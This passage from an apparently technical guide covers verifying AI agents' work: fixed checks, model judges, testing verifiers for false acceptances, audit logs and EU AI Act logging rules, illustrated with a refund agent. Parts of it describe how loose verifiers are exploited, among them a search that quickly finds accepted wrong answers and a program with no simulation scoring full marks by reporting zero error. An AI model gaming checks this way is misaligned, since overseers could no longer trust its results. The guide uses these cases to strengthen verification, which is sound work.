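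No set-up gave a wrong answer, so the pilot couldn't test whether the checks catch plausible mistakes. In informal trials with larger models, the plain agents did finish, but they sometimes gave fluent, unsupported answers that only the judge rejected. Afoud and Wu suggest using a judge heavily during development, writing a fixed check for each error it repeatedly catches, and keeping the judge in production for errors that rules can't express.

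### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code also starts with checks that return a clear pass or fail, such as tests, builds and linters. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) advises developers to write down the corrections they keep making by hand, since some of them are fixed rules. Its example is a rule that rejects any database change that deletes a column without first moving the data. A general-purpose linter wouldn't include this rule, but a project can enforce it with its own check.

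Anthropic recommends getting a second opinion from a model in a fresh context that sees the change and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. An Anthropic training course places this review at the end of the task, while tests and similar checks run as often as needed. The Claude Code guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. The reviewer should therefore flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements, and the agent can treat any other findings as optional.

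Model judges have a larger role where the criteria are subjective. In an Anthropic engineering article on building web pages with agents, a model opens each page, takes screenshots and scores the design. The engineer calibrated the model using examples with detailed scores, which brought its judgments closer to his own and reduced drift between rounds.

### Choosing an arrangement

The table combines the type of condition with its stakes and volume. Volume matters because most of the cost of a fixed check comes at the start. For example, Yu and colleagues used 40 model calls to translate an airline's policy into rules, and those calls cost $1.02 with a frontier model.

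| Type of condition | Stakes and volume | Arrangement | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code can decide it from trusted facts | High stakes, any volume | Fixed check before the action, with a binding verdict | The order belongs to the customer, and the amount is no more than they paid |
| Code can decide it from trusted facts | Low stakes, high volume | Fixed check | The reply states the refunded amount |
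| Code could decide it, but nobody has written the rule | Low stakes, low volume | Model judge or no check until the volume justifies a rule | A one-week extension of the return period for a small promotion |
| It takes judgment | High stakes, low volume | A model judge gathers the evidence and a person decides | An expensive item is defective |
| It takes judgment | Moderate stakes, high volume | Model judge with measured error rates, and a person for doubtful cases | A cheap item is defective |
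| It takes judgment | Low stakes, high volume | Cheap model judge with one revision, then a safe default | The reply is courteous |
| The facts don't exist yet | High stakes, any volume | Wait, then run a fixed check or ask a person | Only an inspection can confirm the fault |

Suppose a customer asks for $45 back on a kettle that she says is defective. The pipeline could handle the request like this, with limits that the company would adjust to its own error rates:

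1. Code validates the call and checks the order's owner, the date and the amount. The agent gets two chances to correct a malformed call or a wrong amount. If the order is too old, the agent explains the refusal and the process ends.
2. A model judge reads the customer's description and photos. If it finds the evidence unclear, or the item costs more than $200, the case goes to a person.
3. Code checks the payment record again immediately before the refund, in case another agent has already paid. If the payment system doesn't respond, the refund waits and a person receives the case.
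4. After the refund call, code reads the payment record to confirm the amount and destination.
5. Code inserts the confirmed amount into the reply, and a cheap judge checks the rest of the text. If the judge rejects it twice, the customer receives a standard message.

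## Testing the verifiers and recording their verdicts

The limits in the kettle example depend on error rates that nobody knows until someone tests the checks. The pipeline itself gives no warning, because a false acceptance looks like a success and a false rejection looks like the agent's mistake. Before relying on any check, fixed or learned, a builder can test it in five steps:

1. Save a sample of the agent's real outputs, along with everything the check would have received. Have people label each output right or wrong without seeing the check's verdict.
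2. Plant known errors in correct outputs, one at a time, so that every condition has some errors to catch.
3. Run a known-good solution through the check, and preferably several that take different forms.
4. Count the false acceptances among the wrong outputs and the false rejections among the right ones, and calculate an interval for each rate.
5. Repeat the test whenever the agent's model, the judge's model, a prompt, a rule or a data source changes.

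The test sample has to include outputs that the check passed, because a team that reviews only flagged work will find false rejections but no false acceptances. Wrong outputs are also scarce. If an agent is right 90% of the time, the team would have to label about 1,000 outputs to find 100 wrong ones. The team can add planted errors, but these may be cruder than a model's real mistakes, so it should report results for planted and real errors separately.

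### What zero errors in 100 means

Suppose the fixed check at the refund desk receives 100 wrong refund calls and rejects them all. If its true false-acceptance rate is *q*, and the calls are a random sample of the agent's errors, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. A check that misses 1% of errors would get a perfect score 37% of the time. A check that misses 3% would still get one about 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for a 95% limit:

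upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%

When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answer. The 3.6% limit for Mohammadi's eight-rule program, which flagged none of 100 correct runs, uses a stricter cut-off of 2.5%.

| Wrong outputs tested | False acceptances | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
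| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Few teams can collect 3,000 wrong refunds. If a condition needs that much assurance and the rule is short, reading the code closely or proving the property may be more practical than testing.

The false-rejection rate also needs an interval. The example refund agent gets 9,000 of every 10,000 refunds right, so a verifier with a 3% false-rejection rate would flag 270 correct refunds, almost as many as the 300 wrong ones the fixed check catches.

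The calculation also assumes independent test cases. If a hundred wrong calls all have the same fault, they test the check on only that fault.

### Fuzzing a verifier

A program can generate the planted errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzed the kind of verifiers developers use to reward models during training. Each verifier had a loose version with deliberate bugs and a strict version without them. For example, the loose mathematics verifier took the first number anywhere in the text as the answer, and the loose code verifier accepted a program that only printed the expected result. The table gives averages over ten runs.

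| Type of output | Wrong outputs per run | Loose version accepted | Strict version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Programs | 100 | 56% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and generated errors to trigger them, so these rates don't describe verifiers in ordinary use. The comparison is useful as a method because each output that the loose version accepts and the strict version rejects gives the builder a specific case to examine. Ray also added the JSON checks one at a time to see what each contributed.

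| Check added | Wrong tool calls still accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 |
| Tool name is correct | 374 |
| Argument values are correct | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate keys | 62 |
| The output is a single JSON object and nothing else | 0 |

Checking argument values removed the most errors, but the size of each drop in errors depends on the mix of planted faults. Ray planted eight kinds of fault, and every drop is close to a multiple of one-eighth of the 500 calls. A real agent's mix might be different. For example, it might almost never duplicate a key but often get a value wrong.

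The JSON and program sets contained no correct outputs, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored the same on them as the strict verifiers. A smaller test included four correct programs among 20, and the strict verifier accepted all four. With so few correct programs tested, it could still wrongly reject as many as 53% of them in general.

Ray then ran some of the cases through existing open-source validators. One of them, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test didn't show how it would treat a readable call with a wrong value. A builder should count parse failures separately, as with lookups that time out.

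A loose check is especially risky when the agent can retry. Ray ran a search program that tried answers from a fixed set of templates, guided only by the verifier's verdicts. Within two attempts, it found a wrong answer that the loose verifier accepted in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 JSON trials. Within four attempts, it had found one in every trial. A language model would not choose its answers the same way, but the result is a good reason to fuzz a check before putting it in a retry loop.

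### Checks that reject good work

Ray's loose verifiers accepted too much, but in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that their own erred mostly by rejecting too much. They built a benchmark in which coding agents restore old software that no longer runs, or write engineering and business software from a specification. The verifiers are hidden programs that grade the results by comparing them with reference values, proving properties or checking that accounts balance.

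While building and auditing these programs, Liu and colleagues found 28 defects. Of these, 24 made the programs reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases. These counts are not error rates, and they may understate false acceptances because people investigate failures more often than passes.

Testing a verifier with a known-good solution won't reveal an error in the expected answers if that solution produced them. One of the verifiers tested software for industrial controllers, which read their inputs and update their outputs in repeated cycles. Its reference program updated a signal one cycle later than the specification's worked example did. The program's output matched the expected answers because it had generated them, so the error went unnoticed until three models produced identical logs showing the update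 one cycle earlier. Liu and colleagues recommend working out some expected answers by hand and storing them with the check.

They also propose three further tests.

The first test is to solve each case by the method the specification prescribes and check whether the verifier accepts the result. When Liu and colleagues did this, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet. At the refund desk, a person could process some past requests using only the policy text the agent receives. If the check rejects those refunds, either the text or the check needs correcting.

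They also look for solutions that fail in the same way. In one case, three models calculated identical foreign-currency amounts and the verifier rejected them all, because the reference had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, since models share errors and the fault can lie elsewhere in the grading code. In another case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The code that generated the reference had repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring it, but the grading code had not.

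The remaining test is to recalculate any number that the agent reports about its own work. One task asked for a program that simulates fluid flow, and the verifier accepted the program's reported error measure without recalculating it. A 134-line program with no simulation could therefore get full marks by copying formulas from the specification and reporting an error of zero. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that had relied on this verifier, even though the strongest models had written real simulations.

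The other false acceptance happened because the pass mark was 90%. A program that converts circuit designs could fail one of 13 cases and still get full marks, even though the verifier had proved its output for that case wrong. A pass mark below 100% can suit approximate measurements, but the verifier should reject any work in which it has proved an error.

After repairing a check, Liu and colleagues rescore the saved outputs if the specification hasn't changed. If the repair adds information to the specification, they run the agent again, because it didn't have that information the first time.

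### Setting a threshold for a model judge

Testing a judge starts with the same labelled outputs. At least two people should label part of the sample independently, because their agreement with each other gives a realistic target for the judge. The builder can use one half of the sample to revise the prompt and the other to measure the error rates, because the judge would look better than it is on the half used for revisions.

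If the judge returns a score, the builder also has to choose the score that counts as a pass. A judge's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the work is right, so that 30% of outputs scored 0.3 are right. Calibration makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't limit the share of right outputs that a threshold flags. If a calibrated judge gives every output either 0.3 or 0.9, and the pipeline flags anything below 0.4, the share of right outputs it flags depends on how many outputs score 0.3.

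| In 1,000 outputs | Easier work | Harder work |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a score of 0.3 | 500 | 900 |
| Outputs with a score of 0.9 | 500 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 600 | 360 |
| Right outputs flagged | 150 | 270 |
| Share of right outputs flagged | 25% | 75% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both columns, yet the false-rejection rate triples.

Scoring an agent after every step creates more chances to stop a run that would have succeeded. If each check independently stopped 5% of good runs, ten checks would stop about 40% of them.

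Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a way to set a threshold that limits the false-rejection rate over the whole run. It works with any judge that returns scores:

1. Collect finished runs with the judge's scores and a label for whether each run succeeded, and split them into two sets.
2. On the first set, fit a simple statistical model for each step that estimates the chance of success from the scores so far.
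3. Convert that estimate into a ratio, M, which measures how much more likely the scores are in a failed run than in a successful one.
4. In the second set, take only the successful runs and note the highest M that each one reached.
5. Choose a threshold high enough that few of the successful runs crossed it, with a margin for chance.
6. Flag a new run as soon as its M crosses the threshold.

If *g* is the estimated chance of success and *π* is the share of all runs that succeed, then:

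M = (1 − g) / g × π / (1 − π)

For example, if 60% of runs succeed but the scores so far suggest a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4), or 6. These scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

The builder chooses the highest acceptable false-rejection rate, *α*, and the acceptable chance, *δ*, that the true rate exceeds *α*. The second set must contain at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, by the same calculation as for the perfect test score. With both values at 5%, the minimum is 59 runs, and the threshold has to equal the highest M that any of them reached. With 200 runs, the threshold can be low enough that four of them cross it, so the method can catch more failures under the same limit. Lowering α to 3%, with δ still at 5%, raises the minimum to 99 runs.

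Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions. The table shows one of them, HotpotQA, with false rejections limited to 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a run if its raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Set the threshold from successful runs, using raw scores | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

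The raw score caught the most failures but exceeded the limit on false rejections. E-valuator stayed within the limit and caught more than twice as many failures as the same thresholding procedure applied to raw scores. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably keep false rejections within the limit.

A limit on false rejections is useful for deciding when to abandon a long run. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping suspect runs early cut token use by 16% but also lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. At the refund desk, the company may care more about wrong refunds that the verifier accepts. It can apply the procedure to failed runs instead and limit false acceptances, but it needs 99 wrong refunds to support a 3% limit.

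The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the labelled ones. A new model, a new type of customer or a revised policy requires a new labelled sample.

### What to store for each verdict

An *audit trail* is a stored record that lets another person see each verdict and, where possible, rerun it. Fixed checks and model judges need different records.

| | Fixed check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
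| Input | The data checked and its hash | The full prompt, with every document and record the judge received |
| Version | The rule, the program and its libraries | The exact model version and the provider |
| Settings | Options and time limits | Sampling, reasoning effort and output limit |
| Result | Pass, fail or "unable to check" | The full output and the verdict that code extracted from it |
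| Evidence | The record, failed test or proof behind the verdict | The passages or values the judge cited |

A *hash* is a short value calculated from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, so a reviewer can use it to confirm that a stored input is the one the check examined. The input can't be recovered from the hash, so the company also has to keep the data to rerun the check.

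If the agent requests a second refund on an order, the entry for the amount check might look like this:

```json
{
  "check": "refund_within_payment",
  "rule_version": 7,
  "program_version": "2.3.1",
  "input_hash": "9f2c81d4",
  "result": "fail",
  "evidence": {
    "paid_cents": 4500,
    "already_refunded_cents": 2000,
    "requested_cents": 4500
  }
}
```

A reviewer can see that $25 was left to refund and that the agent asked for $45. Real hashes are longer.

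It also helps to record how code parsed the output. Ray's logs include the answer the verifier extracted and whether parsing succeeded. In Wahi's prototype, such an entry would have shown that the judge returned no rating and that the software filled in a 3.

Requested settings may differ from those that took effect. Liu and colleagues set an output-length limit in a field that one provider accepted but ignored, so their early runs with that model had no limit. A log of the request alone would still have shown one. Storing the token count that the provider reports makes such a mismatch easier to notice.

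### Rerunning a verdict

A reviewer who has the same input, rule and software can usually rerun a fixed check years later and get the same verdict. For a lookup, the log should also include the value the record held at the time, so that a reviewer can repeat the comparison, though not the query itself. For a flaky test, the log should include every attempt.

A model judge's verdict is harder to reproduce than a non-learned verifier's. A hosted judge may give different verdicts on the same input, and the provider may retire the model. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can keep the model and software fixed. Otherwise, a rerun is closer to a second opinion than a reproduction of the first. If the two verdicts differ, the reviewer learns that the case was close or that something changed, but not which verdict was right.

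The log will usually contain the judge's explanation, but this is more text from the same model and may not show how the judge reached its verdict. The verdict may have depended on something else, such as the agent's confident tone, with a plausible justification written afterward. If the output format puts the verdict first, the model writes the explanation after committing to an answer.

A reviewer can still check the claims in an explanation. If the judge's stated reason for rejecting a refund is that "the amount exceeds the payment", a lookup can show whether it does. The reviewer can also correct the amount and run the judge several times on both versions. If it rejects both equally often, the amount probably didn't determine the verdict. If the rejection rate changes, the amount mattered, but other things may have too.

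### Evidence files

A fixed check can confirm that a model recorded its reasoning and that the facts behind it haven't changed, but it can't confirm that the reasoning is sound. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) describes a scheme based on this idea for requirements that are hard to formalise, such as a warning that must be "prominent".

The agent judges whether the code meets the requirement and writes an *evidence file* containing its reasons and the inputs it used. Before anyone can merge the code, a program checks that the file exists and that the listed inputs are accurate. In an experimental tool called Habeas Codicem, the inputs must include any function or test that the developers have linked to the requirement. If one of them changes, the check fails until the agent reviews its judgment.

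For the defective kettle, the evidence file could list the customer's message, the photos and the version of the returns policy, each with its hash. If the customer sends another photo, the code that assembles the case adds it to the required inputs, and the old judgment no longer passes. Code should build the list of required inputs, because an agent that chooses its own evidence could leave out a photo showing that the kettle was dropped.

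The program can't assess the reasons, so a bad argument passes if its inputs are current. Other agents can reread the files later and look for mistakes, which nikomatsakis calls a "correctness ratchet" because he expects the judgments to improve over time. But he reports no measurements, and a second model can overlook the same error or replace a right judgment with a wrong one. A team could test whether rereading helps by planting bad arguments among the files, then counting how many the later agents find and how many sound arguments they reject.

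### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging in systems it classifies as high-risk. That category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but an ordinary refund agent probably falls outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

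Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists required log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record. Article 12 does not mention prompts, rule versions or hashes, so a company must decide which of these to log in order to trace its system's decisions.

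Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Its *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may change it, especially those on personal data. If customers can dispute a decision after a year, six months of logs may be too little.

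None of these duties applies yet. In 2026, the European Union amended the Act and set new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

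Technical standards are meant to give companies a recognised way to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then and the rest were still in development.

A log that meets these rules can still contain wrong verdicts. If the agent couldn't alter the entries, the log can show that a check ran and what it returned. It doesn't show that the rule matched the policy or that the records were complete. It also doesn't show that the company paid the refund that was approved, unless the pipeline compares the hash of the approved call with that of the executed call. A long run of passes could come from a careful agent or from a check that accepts everything. Each entry can link to the latest test results for that version of the check, including how many wrong outputs it accepted, to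 help a reviewer tell the difference.
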